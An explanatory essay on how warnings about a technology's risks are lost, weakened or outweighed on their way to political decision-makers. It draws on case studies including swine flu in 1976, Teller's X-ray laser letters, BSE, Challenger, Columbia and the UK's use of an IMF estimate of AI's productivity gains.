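# How political decision-makers receive briefings that mix a technology's promise and its risks

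## What counts as a mixed briefing and a lost caveat

Most politicians have never studied the technologies they make decisions about, so they depend on briefings, such as a memo from officials, a set of slides or an hour with a company's chief executive. A mixed briefing is a spoken or written account that tells a decision-maker about both the benefits and the risks of a technology. A "decision-maker" here is an elected politician or a minister with power over the matter. Officials and staff prepare, shorten and deliver the briefing, but they do not make the decision. Governments have been briefed this way on nuclear power, vaccines, modified crops and artificial intelligence (AI), and a common complaint is that decision-makers heard about the promise but not the danger. To check this complaint, which is easy to make after something has gone wrong, we need to identify what information was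 lost and at what point.

### Three kinds of caveat

A caveat is a statement that limits a claim. It may describe a possible harm, the uncertainty in an estimate, or a condition on which a benefit depends.

A few paragraphs of economics can include a promised gain, its uncertainty, its conditions and the harms that may come with it. The International Monetary Fund (IMF) lends to governments and reviews their economies. Its *Slowdown in Global Medium-Term Growth* (2024) includes an estimate that AI will raise British productivity by 0.9 to 1.5 percent a year, a range that reflects uncertainty. The IMF's economists credit the gain to conditions in Britain, namely its digital infrastructure, skilled workers, capacity for innovation and regulation. They also describe harms. About 60 percent of jobs in advanced economies are exposed to AI, and in half of those, automation could lower wages or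 make the job obsolete. In their model of Britain, incomes rise by 2 percent for low earners and by almost 14 percent for high earners.

Uncertainty differs from downside risk, which is the chance and size of a harmful outcome, because an uncertain estimate can be wrong in either direction. Van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues (2019), in *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science*, separate direct uncertainty, about the number itself, from indirect uncertainty, about the quality of the evidence behind it. A range conveys at most the direct kind. The two ends of the IMF's range seem to match two scenarios that its economists modelled, so they reflect different assumptions more than a measured margin of error. In a separate report on Britain that year, IMF staff expressed the doubt in words, noting "high uncertainty" about AI's effect on productivity. Bellon, Deb and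 colleagues (2026), in *Unlocking AI-Led Productivity Growth in the United Kingdom*, still found published estimates of the total gain over a decade ranging from below 1 percent to 35 percent. For Britain they cite 0.1 to 0.5 percent a year, but on a narrower measure of productivity than the 2024 figure.

On 13 January 2025 the British government launched a plan to speed up the use of AI and used the 2024 estimate to publicise it. The UK Government's press release *Prime Minister sets out blueprint to turbocharge AI* (2025) includes the condition "if AI is fully embraced" and a gain of "as much as 1.5 percentage points a year". It leaves out the lower figure and the finding on inequality, and adds a sum of money, up to an average of £47 billion a year over a decade. The Intelligent Data Centres headline *UK Government unveils £47bn AI investment plan* then presented that possible gain as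 money the government was about to invest.

Other officials qualified their figures better. In HM Treasury's *Business* (July 2025), a parliamentary answer, the minister Lord Livermore repeated the 1.5-point figure with the condition "if we embrace it fully and safely". The UK Government's later *Interim government response to the AI Champions AI adoption plans* gives the full range of a different estimate, 0.4 to 1.3 percentage points, from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development.

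These public texts are poor evidence of what ministers knew. A minister could have read the whole IMF analysis and still let the press office quote the most favorable number.

### The steps between a warning and a choice

A caveat has to get through five steps to count in a decision: somebody has to say it, the people between the briefer and the decision-maker have to pass it on, and the decision-maker has to understand it, believe it and act on it. Acting on it can mean stopping the project, adding a safeguard, asking for more evidence, or weighing the harm and accepting it.

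The list draws on disaster research. *Communication of Emergency Public Warnings* (Mileti and Sorensen, 1990), a review for the US Federal Emergency Management Agency, helped to establish a sequence for how the public responds to a flood or hurricane warning. People receive the warning, understand it, believe it, check it with others, conclude that it concerns them, and decide whether they need to act and whether they can. Unlike householders, ministers have staff between them and the source, so the list includes a separate step for passing the information on.

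In *Conflict Warnings as Persuasion Attempts*, Meyer, De Franco and Otto (2019) address a similar question about foreign policy, asking why policy-makers accept some warnings of war and ignore, disbelieve or fail to act on others. In a companion chapter, *A Theory of Conflict Warning as Persuasion in Foreign Policy*, they point out that a warning can mix claims about what is happening, why it matters and what to do. A minister may accept that a harm is possible and serious, yet reject the briefer's remedy. They conclude that looking only at whether prevention followed is too crude a way to measure a warning's effect.

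In the American swine flu programme of 1976, a caveat changed as it passed up through the government. After an unfamiliar influenza virus appeared among soldiers at Fort Dix, federal health officials proposed to vaccinate the whole country. Neustadt and Fineberg, in *The Swine Flu Affair*, reconstructed the decision two years later from documents and interviews. In their chapter *Cooper Endorses*, the government's vaccine advisers recalled having put the chance of epidemic spread at figures such as 2 or 20 percent, mostly without saying so. David Sencer, head of the Center for Disease Control, wrote of a "strong possibility" in his memo. David Mathews, the Secretary of Health, Education and Welfare, asked about the probability and was told that it was unknown. He then wrote to the budget director that there was evidence there "will be a major flu epidemic this coming fall", and projected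 a million American deaths.

Scholars of organisations call it uncertainty absorption when people pass on a conclusion without the evidence and doubts behind it. The caveat in this case limited a claim about danger, so losing it made the threat look bigger. A lost caveat can therefore exaggerate a technology's risks as well as its promise.

### Lost, or heard and outweighed

A caveat is lost when the decision-maker does not have it in usable form when deciding, because nobody said it, somebody cut it, or the decision-maker misunderstood it. It is outweighed when the decision-maker understood it and went ahead because the benefits looked larger or the alternative looked worse. Whether that was reasonable depends on the evidence at the time, so a bad result does not prove the decision was unreasonable. A leader may also understand a warning and dismiss it for no good reason.

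President Gerald Ford's decision on swine flu involved caveats of both sorts. *Ford Announces*, another chapter of the same book, recounts a meeting on 22 March 1976 at which his advisers told him that the pandemic might never come and that he would then look like a spendthrift and an alarmist. They also warned that the states might not cope and the vaccine might be late. One participant remembered calling it a no-win position politically. Ford heard these drawbacks and judged that they were outweighed. He later recalled answering that "you ought to gamble on the side of caution".

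Nobody warned Ford about serious side effects, children's doses, liability insurance, disagreement among experts, the health service's trouble with the press, or damage to his own credibility. These problems gave the programme its bad reputation. The government eventually withheld the vaccine after linking it with Guillain-Barré syndrome, which often paralyses and sometimes kills. Most of Ford's aides said afterwards that some of these problems were unforeseeable. Neustadt and Fineberg tend to disagree, and think staff could have found signs of each if they had looked hard enough. The dispute matters for the definition because a harm no one could have known about is not a lost caveat.

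Two days later Ford put the plan to a room of scientists, asked for objections, and offered to hear doubts privately in the Oval Office. No one came forward. One of the experts later regretted not telling him to wait until the threat was certain. The caveat was lost at the first step because no one raised it with the president.

Telling the cases apart takes records from the time, and each sort of record covers a different part of the route.

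| Record | What it can establish | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Briefing papers and drafts | Whether someone wrote the caveat down, and who changed it | Whether the decision-maker read it |
| Minutes and meeting notes | Whether someone raised it aloud, and the reply | Whether the decision-maker understood it |
| Later statements | What the decision-maker repeated, and the reasons given | What the decision-maker knew but left unsaid |
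| Test questions after the briefing | Whether the decision-maker grasped the chance and size of the harm | How much it weighed in the choice |

Ford's briefing packet for 22 March had an attachment headed "Uncertainties", in which budget aides listed the hardest questions they could find at short notice. Neustadt and Fineberg learned from interviews that Theodore Cooper, the assistant secretary for health, "made short work of it" at the meeting. Someone with only the file would miss this and conclude that the doubts had reached the president.

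The best evidence that one consideration outweighed another is a text from the time that names both. Klein, in an article for History.com, quotes such a line from Sencer's memo: the administration could tolerate unnecessary health spending better than unnecessary deaths and illness. The comparison does not include harm from the vaccine.

Leaving a caveat out of a public statement is much weaker evidence that it was lost. According to Hansard (2025), the official record of the British Parliament, the technology secretary Peter Kyle opened his statement on the AI plan with a long account of its benefits and gave no IMF figure. When a Liberal Democrat MP pressed him on trust, he promised to have "safety assured from the outset". A researcher who read only the opening speech could easily have concluded that he was no longer considering safety.

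Test questions are the rarest of these records. The Royal Statistical Society's *New RSS survey tests statistical skills of MPs* reports that 52 percent of 101 British MPs correctly gave the chance of two heads from two coin tosses as 25 percent. *Royal Statistical Society*, a summary by the pollster Savanta, reports that 16 percent correctly answered a question about false positives in a medical test. These questions test general skill with probability. To find out whether a minister understood a particular warning, somebody would have to ask the minister, soon after the briefing, how likely the harm was, how bad it would be and what would prevent it.

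### Two calculations with invented numbers

Suppose that a technology has a 95 percent chance of bringing a gain of 100 and a 5 percent chance of causing a loss of 3,000, in millions of pounds or any other unit. These numbers are invented. To get the expected value, multiply each outcome by its chance and add the results:

0.95 × 100 + 0.05 × (−3,000) = 95 − 150 = −55

Without the caveat, the same briefing shows a gain of 100. A decision-maker who goes by expected value would reject the project based on the full briefing but approve it based on the shortened one.

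The break-even point is a chance of loss of 100 in 3,100, or about 3.2 percent. Suppose a minister hears the warning of 5 percent, takes a second opinion, and has good grounds to put the chance at 2 percent. The expected value is now 98 − 60 = +38, so approval is reasonable. Another minister, whose staff cut the warning, also approves. The two decisions look identical from outside, and the outcome will usually not show which minister heard the warning, because even at 5 percent the harm does not occur nineteen times in twenty.

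Now follow the caveat up the building. It goes from an analyst to a section head, then to a policy team, then to the minister's private office, and finally to the minister. That makes four handovers. Suppose, again inventing the number, that each one keeps the caveat with probability 0.8, independently of the others:

0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 ≈ 0.41

Masters explains in *Behind the numbers* that the probability of several independent events all happening is the product of their probabilities, the same rule behind the MPs' coin question. Everyone in this chain is fairly careful, but the caveat still arrives only 41 percent of the time. For it to arrive 80 percent of the time, each handover would have to keep it about 95 percent of the time.

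Both sums are incomplete. The expected value puts every gain and loss on one scale, regardless of who gains or loses. It uses the 5 percent as if it were known, when the estimate may be unreliable, and it sets the loss from saying no at zero. It also leaves out any trial run or safeguard that would reduce the loss. A government may also refuse a small chance of ruin even when the expected value is positive.

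The handover calculation assumes that a caveat either survives intact or disappears, but the odds on swine flu changed at each desk. It also assumes that each desk keeps or drops the caveat independently, which is doubtful. If a single cause, such as a one-page limit on every memo, determines whether all four desks keep the caveat, its chance of arriving rises from 41 to 80 percent. Leaders also have more than one source. Two independent chains, each with a 41 percent chance of delivering the caveat, would deliver it at least once about 65 percent of the time.

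### What experiments and case histories can show

Evidence about real leaders comes mostly in two forms. One is the randomised survey experiment, in which a researcher writes two versions of a briefing that differ in only one feature, such as whether the warning appears. Each politician reads one version, chosen at random, and everyone answers the same questions. Random assignment should make the two groups alike on average in party, experience and temperament, so if their answers differ by more than chance would explain, the changed feature caused the difference.

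A case history follows one actual decision through documents, meetings and participants' memories. It can show who changed "unknown" to "will", which no survey could. But it cannot show what would have happened with a different briefing, such as whether Ford would have held back if someone had told him about side effects. Hindsight may also have affected the accounts people gave Neustadt and Fineberg of what they had thought in March 1976, because they already knew how the programme had ended.

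In experiments, the choice is usually hypothetical, and the politician answers alone, without staff or colleagues and with no election at stake. The result is also an average across many people, which may be a poor guide to how one prime minister would respond. Vis and Stolwijk (2020), in *Conducting quantitative studies with the participation of political elites*, describe such research as typically challenging, and small samples are a large part of the reason. If 100 legislators are split into two groups of 50, a difference of less than about 20 percentage points between the groups could easily be due to chance. Many researchers therefore test students or the general public and assume that politicians would respond similarly.

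Case histories suffer from selection bias. Scholars tend to pick disasters, and most disasters were preceded by a warning. In King's College London's *When and why are warnings about violent conflict heeded*, the political scientist Christoph Meyer asks whether writers on ignored warnings have exaggerated how good the warnings were and underrated how hard it was for leaders to know whom to believe. Answering that question would require counting the warnings that leaders set aside and that no disaster followed, but scholars seldom write case histories about those.

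## How a technology's advocates shape the warnings they give

A warning about a new technology has to start with someone who understands it, often someone building it. Builders have run the tests and seen the failures, but they also need money or permission, sometimes from the politician they are briefing. Such a briefer can weaken a warning without lying, by choosing which doubts to mention, putting the promise first and describing ambiguous test results in hopeful words.

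In the American Physical Society's *Physics and Society* (1989), the physicist José Fulco listed the pressures on American weapons scientists: a mission to supply superior weapons, their own views on how to use them, a scientific interest in more sophisticated systems, and the need to keep their laboratories going. This is a critic's judgement, since Fulco wanted the University of California to supervise its weapons laboratories more closely. But there is an unusually full record of what scientists at one of those laboratories, Lawrence Livermore, told the government about a single invention.

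### The X-ray laser letters

In March 1983 President Ronald Reagan called for a defence against nuclear missiles, which became the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), or "Star Wars". The Livermore laboratory was already working on Excalibur, an X-ray laser that would use the energy of a nuclear explosion to fire beams at missiles in flight. Its best-known advocate was Edward Teller, who had helped found the laboratory and led the development of the hydrogen bomb. Roy Woodruff was the associate director responsible for the research.

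Teller could be cautious about lasers he wasn't promoting himself. In November 1983 Reagan's science adviser, the physicist George Keyworth, wrote in a memo now held by the Reagan Library that Teller and his colleagues saw no proven technology that merited massive spending, "except, in Edward's case, X-ray lasers".

On 22 December Teller wrote to Keyworth that the X-ray laser was ready for engineering. A year later he wrote to Paul Nitze, the chief arms control negotiator, and Robert McFarlane, the national security adviser, about Super-Excalibur, a far brighter design that existed mainly as a theory. Nitze was about to leave on a trip that Teller feared would restrict Livermore's work. Nitze noted in *Memorandum of a Telephone Conversation* (1985) that Teller had phoned to say there was a real possibility of new developments within three years, and that many of their friends took "too conservative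 a view".

Woodruff drafted corrections to the letters to Keyworth and Nitze. He sent neither, but he sent officials other accounts of the research. The General Accounting Office, which investigates for Congress, later compared the wording in *Strategic Defense Initiative Program* (1988).

| Subject | Teller's letters | Woodruff's unsent corrections | What Woodruff sent to officials |
|---|---|---|---|
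| Did test results match predictions? | "Essentially quantitative agreement" on three measurements | "Solid qualitative agreement" | "Excellent quantitative agreement" on two, "solid qualitative agreement" on the third |
| Was the laser ready for engineering? | Yes | No, critical physics experiments had to come first | More data needed before anyone could judge whether a weapon was feasible |
| What could Super-Excalibur do? | One laser "the size of an executive desk" could potentially destroy the whole Soviet land-based missile force, if launched within its view | "Not impossible, but very unlikely" | Simpler in concept, but the physics might prove more difficult |

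The choice between "quantitative" and "qualitative" mattered because a close match with predictions meant the scientists broadly understood the physics. The GAO found no agreed figure, such as 80 percent, at which one word should replace the other, so the choice was partly a matter of tone.

Teller's letters contained caveats. He told McFarlane that Super-Excalibur might be accomplished "in principle", "assuming even moderate support, together with considerable luck". Support meant money, so this caveat was also a request for funds. Woodruff similarly tied his correction to Nitze to funding. He wrote that the original Excalibur's target brightness could not be reached that century at current funding, but could be reached much sooner with about $150 million a year. A full weapon would then cost several billion dollars more.

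Even Woodruff seems to have expressed milder doubts outside the laboratory than inside it. In a draft he circulated inside Livermore in early 1985, he wrote that it was "much too early to sell this as anything more than a concept". The GAO reports only the milder remark about difficult physics from the version he sent to the Department of Energy.

### Why the corrections stayed at Livermore

Woodruff later complained to the university that Roger Batzel, the laboratory's director, knew Teller's information was inaccurate. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Teller Gave Flawed Data on X-Ray Laser, Scientist Says* (1987), Woodruff wrote that Batzel "refused to transmit correcting technical information or allow me to do so". Batzel told the GAO that he had "preferred" that the letters not be sent, though a subordinate may take a director's preference as an order.

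Batzel's reasons were that Keyworth, a physicist, had already received briefings on the laser and knew Teller to be a "technical optimist", and that the 1984 letters broke no laws of physics and included many qualifiers. Batzel also objected to Woodruff discussing budgets with an arms negotiator, since such requests normally went through the Department of Energy, and suggested that Woodruff make his point to Nitze in person.

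Woodruff spoke briefly with Keyworth in February 1984 and spent about two hours with Nitze a year later, going through Teller's letter in detail. But he left Nitze nothing in writing, so anyone who later consulted the file would find Teller's claims without Woodruff's answer. He never put his case to McFarlane or to William Casey, the director of the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA). Teller's protégé Lowell Wood briefed Casey in April 1985, using artist's drawings of the laser in action and test results that Livermore believed at the time but later found to be incorrect.

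That summer, in *Memorandum From the Science Advisor to the President*, Keyworth (1985) alerted Reagan's chief of staff to "startling claims" about Excalibur a few hours before Teller was due to see the president. He expected Teller to ask for $50 million to $80 million for underground tests. He called the laser's feasibility uncertain and warned that, if it worked, it would be "a powerful preemptive attack weapon" and therefore destabilising. The passages of Teller's letters that the GAO quotes do not mention this danger.

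In his diary that evening, Reagan recorded Teller's report on missile defence and the "bad news" that Congress was cutting research funds, but mentioned no doubts about the laser. Historians have found no minutes, so nobody can say whether he heard any. Keyworth was enthusiastic too, and in the same memo he called two other Livermore lasers "breakthroughs" that could allow a demonstration of SDI's feasibility by 1988 or 1989.

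### The inquiry and the defence of Teller

Woodruff resigned as associate director in October 1985 and said that Batzel then downgraded him to an entry-level analyst's post. After his complaint became public, Congressman George Brown asked the GAO to investigate.

The GAO's findings gave Teller considerable support. Livermore's managers, including Woodruff, had made claims similar to most of those that Woodruff called "overly optimistic and technically incorrect". The laboratory's scientists disagreed about whether Teller's statements were accurate. Most of those who gave an opinion thought that reaching Super-Excalibur's brightness within a few years was conceivable or not impossible, especially with substantial support. That is weak backing, since Woodruff had also called the desk-sized weapon "not impossible" but "very unlikely".

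Two reviewers for the Department of Energy had already concluded that Teller and Wood were optimistic but had spoken as individuals, not for the laboratory. One of them, John Foster, noted that the officials concerned did not feel misled and had heard similar presentations from other advocates of "visionary" technologies. After its own inquiry, the university called the dispute "a valid difference of opinion". Energy Secretary John Herrington said that he would "put my money on Dr. Teller" and that opponents of SDI were using Woodruff, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Energy Secretary Warns Weapons Scientists Not to Disagree in Public*.

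This defence has limits. The GAO compared Teller's statements with the laboratory's official ones and did not determine whether either side was correct. It found Teller mostly in line with his laboratory, but the laboratory may also have been too optimistic. It also found no official estimate of when Super-Excalibur would arrive, whereas Teller had suggested a few years. Batzel told Congress in 1986 that no data supported the claim about the desk-sized laser, though he later added that none refuted it. GAO (1986) described the X-ray laser as a research programme "with many unresolved issues". Both reviewers had run weapons laboratories, Foster at Livermore and George Dacey elsewhere. Officials also had an obvious reason to deny being fooled.

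The argument continued into 1989. The Scientist's *National Lab Briefs* reports that Congressman Pete Stark called on the GAO to retract its findings. The agency refused, saying that some scientists might have changed their minds but it had accurately reported what they said at the time.

It is hard to tell how much difference the letters made. The journalist William Broad argued in *Teller's War*, a book Fallows reviews under the same title, that Star Wars got as far as it did largely because of Teller. The letters cannot explain Reagan's original announcement, which came nine months before the earliest of them. Keyworth and Nitze heard Woodruff's objections, so the caveat reached them, but it may not have reached McFarlane and Casey.

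None of this proves that Teller disbelieved what he wrote. The accusation over Livermore's later National Ignition Facility, a giant laser built for fusion research, was more serious. Taxpayers for Common Sense, an advocacy group, cites a GAO report that officials knowingly played down the facility's technical problems and that its builders understated the cost to win initial funding. The facility achieved fusion ignition in 2022, but Congress had approved it based on a misleading price.

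### The certainty trough

In *Inventing Accuracy*, a study of nuclear missile guidance systems, the sociologist Donald MacKenzie (1990) gave a more general account of who doubts a technology. He sketched a curve of uncertainty against people's distance from where knowledge about the technology is produced. Those who build and test the system see a fair amount of uncertainty because they know how much judgement goes into each result. People who are committed to the programme but only use its results see the least, and this dip in the curve is called the "certainty trough". Uncertainty is highest among outsiders who distrust the institution or support a rival technology.

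MacKenzie based this on interviews and documents about missile guidance. *Mackenzie's Certainty Trough, Nuclear Missiles and "Science Abuse"* (2007), a reading group's blog post, describes one of his examples, Barry Goldwater, who made doubts about missile accuracy an issue in his 1964 presidential campaign. Goldwater was an Air Force reserve general who favoured crewed bombers, so he fits the part of the curve for supporters of a rival technology. But the curve is a sketch, and MacKenzie did not measure certainty in a sample of people at each distance from the technology.

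A later study of climate science found a counterexample. For *Seductive Simulations?* (2005), anthropologist Myanna Lahsen observed and interviewed climate modellers and found that they were sometimes less able than users to see their models' shortcomings. She also found it hard to separate producers from users, because many groups contributed to each model.

The Livermore case only partly fits MacKenzie's pattern. Woodruff, who was close to the work, had doubts, and Herrington, who depended on the laboratory's results, had few. But Teller was also close to the work and was very confident, while Keyworth was sceptical of Excalibur even though he served the president who had launched SDI. If MacKenzie's pattern holds on average, it creates a problem for politicians, because the officials and programme managers who usually brief them have the fewest doubts, and the people with the strongest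 doubts are easy to dismiss as opponents.

### Why analysts give one number

Analysts with no stake in a project can also leave out uncertainty. The economist Charles Manski calls exact predictions that the evidence cannot support "incredible certitude". In *Policy Analysis with Incredible Certitude* (2011), he discusses the Congressional Budget Office, which estimates the cost of bills for the US Congress. In March 2010 it predicted that health insurance reform would reduce the federal deficit by $138 billion over a decade. It gave no range, although the result depended on how millions of people, employers and insurers would respond to new rules.

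Manski attributes this partly to convention, since Congress expects a single figure, and partly to rewards. Scientists gain recognition for strong and novel findings, and an impatient public favours simple analyses with clear recommendations. An analyst can always reach an exact answer by making stronger assumptions, but each added assumption makes the answer less believable.

Economists have often told Manski that officials cannot or will not deal with uncertainty. They like to repeat a story in which President Lyndon Johnson supposedly told a forecaster, "Ranges are for cattle. Give me a number." Manski replies that there is little evidence for their claim. He argues that ordinary people give sensible answers when asked for probabilities in surveys, and that the Bank of England has long published its inflation forecasts as fan charts showing a range of possible outcomes. He also thinks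 officials make worse decisions when they aren't given a range.

An example with invented numbers, using a rule from Manski's work, shows how a range can change a choice. Suppose that an existing programme brings a benefit of 10 per person and a new one will bring somewhere between 4 and 20. A minister who sees only the midpoint, 12, would move everyone to the new programme. If it turned out to be worth 4, the loss compared with the best choice would be 6 per person. Moving nobody could cost 10 per person, if the new programme turned out to be worth 20. To make the worst possible loss as small as it can be, the minister should move this share of people:

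(20 − 10) / (20 − 4) = 0.625

The worst loss is then 3.75 per person, whichever extreme turns out to be true. This works for a benefit scheme that a government can introduce gradually, but not for a project it must either build or cancel. Manski's reply also leaves a practical problem, because an analyst who gives an honest range may still lose the minister's attention to a rival who gives one confident number.

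### Reasons to exaggerate a danger

Incentives can also push a briefer to exaggerate a danger, because a frightening threat attracts attention and money, especially when the briefer has a remedy to offer. Teller told Nitze that the Soviet Union had started research on the X-ray laser before the United States. Keyworth expected Teller to tell Reagan that only the Soviets were working on it, although the U.S. Department of Energy was funding such work.

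The White House was also accused of overstatement in May 1986, when the New York Times reported that the CIA disputed its claims about Soviet progress in missile defence. Gates (1986), a senior CIA official, sent the article to colleagues and asked how to handle the damage "without sacrificing our objectivity". Analysts can evidently suffer for correcting an exaggerated threat, much as Woodruff did for correcting an exaggerated promise.

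A company may stress a danger to obtain rules that hurt its competitors. The economist Bruce Yandle named this pattern "bootleggers and Baptists" in 1983. Baptists supported bans on Sunday liquor sales for moral reasons, and bootleggers benefited because legal shops had to close. When AI companies warn about their own products, critics suspect a similar motive.

A health official who stays silent before an epidemic risks more blame than one who raises a false alarm. This may help explain why the 1976 swine flu warnings became more alarming as they reached more senior officials.

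A warning can be true even when the briefer stands to benefit from giving it. Keyworth distrusted the claims made for Excalibur, but he agreed that the Soviets were working on the same technology. He recommended that the United States continue its research as a "hedge" against a Soviet breakthrough.

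## How caveats disappear between the expert and the leader

The people who pass advice from the expert to the leader have the job of shortening it. They merge each warning with other advice, reword it and decide how much of the doubt is worth the next reader's time. March and Simon (1993) call this effect "uncertainty absorption" in *Organizations*, a classic of management theory first published in 1958, and the swine flu memos of 1976 are an example.

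In a hypothetical case, an engineer tests a valve twenty times, and it sticks once, in the cold, for no reason she can find. Her manager reports that the valve works apart from a minor cold-weather problem. The director's summary says that the valve passed. Nobody has lied, but the director can no longer see that the valve failed once in twenty tests, or that the cause is unknown. He can only decide whether to trust the manager. March and Simon saw that this gives considerable power to whoever writes the summary.

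Organisations have to condense evidence for ministers, because a minister who received all of it would have time for nothing else. This becomes a problem when it removes a doubt that would have changed the decision. Official inquiries give the best view of how that happens, because they can compel people to hand over drafts and e-mails.

### The second half of a warning about beef

In 1988 the British government asked the zoologist Richard Southwood to chair a working party on bovine spongiform encephalopathy (BSE), or "mad cow disease". Cattle caught this fatal brain disease from feed containing the remains of other cattle. Southwood later told a public inquiry that the chief medical officer, Donald Acheson, had feared "potentially a very serious problem". According to Times Higher Education's *Too secret...too late*, Southwood found a "marked tendency to be optimistic" among scientists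 and civil servants at the agriculture ministry.

The Southwood working party reported in February 1989. It considered BSE "most unlikely" to have any implications for human health, but added that if this assessment was wrong, "the implications would be extremely serious".

Government kept repeating the first half of that judgement but not the second. Lord Phillips, who led the public inquiry, concluded in *The BSE Inquiry* (2000) that people had lost sight of the warning and cited Southwood's report as if it had scientifically established that the risk was remote, when it offered a provisional opinion. In May 1990 Acheson himself assured the public that everyone, including hospital patients, could safely eat beef. In March 1996 ministers announced that BSE had probably infected people, and more than 170 people in Britain have since died of the human form.

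Officials kept the chance of harm and dropped its size, and a small chance on its own sounds like a reason to relax.

Part of the warning survived. In November 1989 the government took the serious precaution of banning the cattle organs most likely to carry the infection from human food. But the inquiry found that ministers and officials had played down the ban's importance to public health, and slaughterhouses did not follow it strictly. Phillips also found that the government had not lied, but had believed the risk was remote and had been preoccupied with preventing a scare.

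### Challenger: two estimates and one long night

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart soon after launch on 28 January 1986, killing its crew of seven. NASA officials, not politicians, approved the launch, so the case covers only part of the route from expert to political leader. But a presidential commission questioned, under oath, almost everyone involved in that part.

The physicist Richard Feynman served on the Challenger commission. In *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, an appendix to the commission's report, he found that estimates of the chance of losing a shuttle and its crew ranged from about 1 in 100 to 1 in 100,000. The working engineers gave the higher figures and management the very low ones. He pointed out that at 1 in 100,000, NASA could launch a shuttle every day for 300 years and expect to lose only one.

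The shuttles eventually flew 135 missions, and NASA lost two. If the chance of loss on each flight is a constant *p*, and flights are independent, the probability of losing two or more is:

1 − (1 − p)^135 − 135p(1 − p)^134

With the engineers' 1 in 100, this comes to about 39 percent. With management's 1 in 100,000, it is roughly one in a million.

Feynman offered two explanations for the thousandfold gap between the engineers' and managers' estimates of the risk. Managers may have wanted to assure the government of success in order to keep its money, or they may have sincerely believed their figure, which would mean an "almost incredible lack of communication" with their own engineers. His appendix doesn't show that a warning from the engineers was weakened as it was passed up to managers. Managers also had their own argument, set out in a 1985 NASA document, that the probability of success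 for a crewed flight was "necessarily very close to 1.0" and that engineering judgement was preferable to numerical probabilities.

The engineers also disagreed among themselves. Engineers at the manufacturer put the chance of failure of the main engines alone at 1 in 10,000, NASA's engineers at the Marshall Space Flight Center put it at 1 in 300, and an independent consultant put it at 1 or 2 in 100. The manufacturer's estimate was much closer to management's than Marshall's was. Similarly, Teller was more confident about his laser than others at his laboratory were.

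The night before the Challenger launch is better evidence of uncertainty absorption, because the commission could follow one caveat from person to person. Rubber O-rings sealed the joints of the shuttle's booster rockets. The forecast for launch time was about 26°F, and the coldest O-rings on any earlier flight had been at 53°F. Engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, feared that cold, stiff rubber would seal too slowly. Thiokol engineer Roger Boisjoly compared it to shoving a brick into a crack instead of a sponge. The messages below come from testimony in *The Contributing Cause of The Accident*, by the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident.

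| When | Who told whom | What they passed on |
|---|---|---|
| 27 January, about 9 p.m. | Thiokol's engineers to NASA managers | Do not launch with the O-rings below 53°F |
| About 11 p.m. | Thiokol's managers to the same NASA managers | The cold is a concern, but the data are inconclusive, and we recommend launching |
| About 11:30 p.m. | Lawrence Mulloy, NASA's booster manager, to Arnold Aldrich, the shuttle programme manager | Bad weather at sea may stop ships recovering parts of the boosters (nothing about O-rings) |
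| 28 January, about 5 a.m. | Mulloy and his superior, Stanley Reinartz, to William Lucas, the director of Marshall | Some people at Thiokol had a concern about the weather, and it has been resolved |

Thiokol reversed its advice during a half-hour break in a teleconference. Just before the break, George Hardy, a senior engineer at Marshall, had said he was "appalled" by Thiokol's recommendation not to launch, but that he would not launch against the contractor's advice. During the break, a Thiokol executive told Robert Lund, the company's head of engineering, to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Lund testified that the company usually had to prove it was ready to fly, but that evening it tried to prove that the booster would not work and was unable to.

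The managers on that call heard the caveat and overruled it. They had some grounds, because Boisjoly could not quantify the danger and someone pointed out that hot gas had also leaked past a seal on a flight at 75°F. Boisjoly answered that the leak on the coldest flight had been much worse.

The caveat was lost above them. Shortly after a two-hour argument about whether the seals would hold, Mulloy spoke to Aldrich about the weather at sea. He told the commission that the O-rings were a matter for his own level of management and "had been resolved". Describing the issue as resolved was most of the problem, because it conveyed that the argument had ended but not what had been said.

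Lucas testified that he would have objected to the launch if he had known that nearly all of Thiokol's engineers opposed it. The commission thought it "highly unlikely" that the top officials would have launched if they had known all the facts. The commission may be right, but Lucas could hardly have testified otherwise after seven people had died.

NASA had listed the O-rings since 1982 as a part whose failure could destroy the shuttle. After a seal failed in 1985, the agency placed a formal constraint on launches, and Mulloy waived it for six flights in a row. Neither Aldrich nor Jesse Moore, the most senior official in the launch chain, knew of the constraint or the waivers. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident concluded in *An Accident Rooted in History* that even as the joint's problems grew worse, NASA minimised them in management briefings and reports.

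### Columbia: the last line of a slide

On 16 January 2003, a piece of insulating foam fell off the shuttle Columbia's fuel tank during launch and hit the left wing. Engineers on the Debris Assessment Team tried to work out how bad the damage was while the shuttle was in orbit. The shuttle broke up as it returned on 1 February, killing all seven astronauts.

The engineers used a computer model, Crater, that its makers had calibrated with small pieces of foam. One slide in their briefing was titled "Review of Test Data Indicates Conservatism for Tile Penetration", which sounds reassuring. The slide's last line read "Volume of ramp is 1920cu in vs 3 cu in for test". Readers had to reach that line and divide 1,920 by 3 to learn that the engineers thought the debris was 640 times larger than anything in the test data. Later analysis put it at 400 times.

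The Columbia Accident Investigation Board (2003) printed an analysis of this slide by Edward Tufte, a Yale expert on presenting information. He noted that "Conservatism" described the choice of test models, not the predicted damage to the tiles. The words "significant" and "significantly" appeared five times, with meanings ranging from barely detectable to enough damage to kill everyone. Tufte proposed the title "Review of Test Data Indicates Irrelevance of Two Models" instead. In a web post, *Columbia Accident Investigation Board*, Tufte (2003) remarked that the board's members had clearly had enough of NASA's PowerPoint slides, which they had several times received in place of technical reports.

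The engineers' slide included the caveat but made it easy to miss. The caveat was then lost as the time given to the subject shrank. The team had already shortened its briefing to fit the schedule, and it still took 40 minutes. The Mission Management Team, the senior group running the flight, spent three minutes on the whole subject. Worried e-mails between engineers at two NASA centres never reached that group.

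Two flights before Columbia's, foam had struck a booster. The review for the next flight dealt with the doubt this raised by restating old assessments. That flight landed safely, and nobody mentioned the strike at Columbia's own review. During Columbia's flight, Linda Ham, who chaired the Mission Management Team, looked up the reasoning from the earlier review and called it "lousy" in an e-mail.

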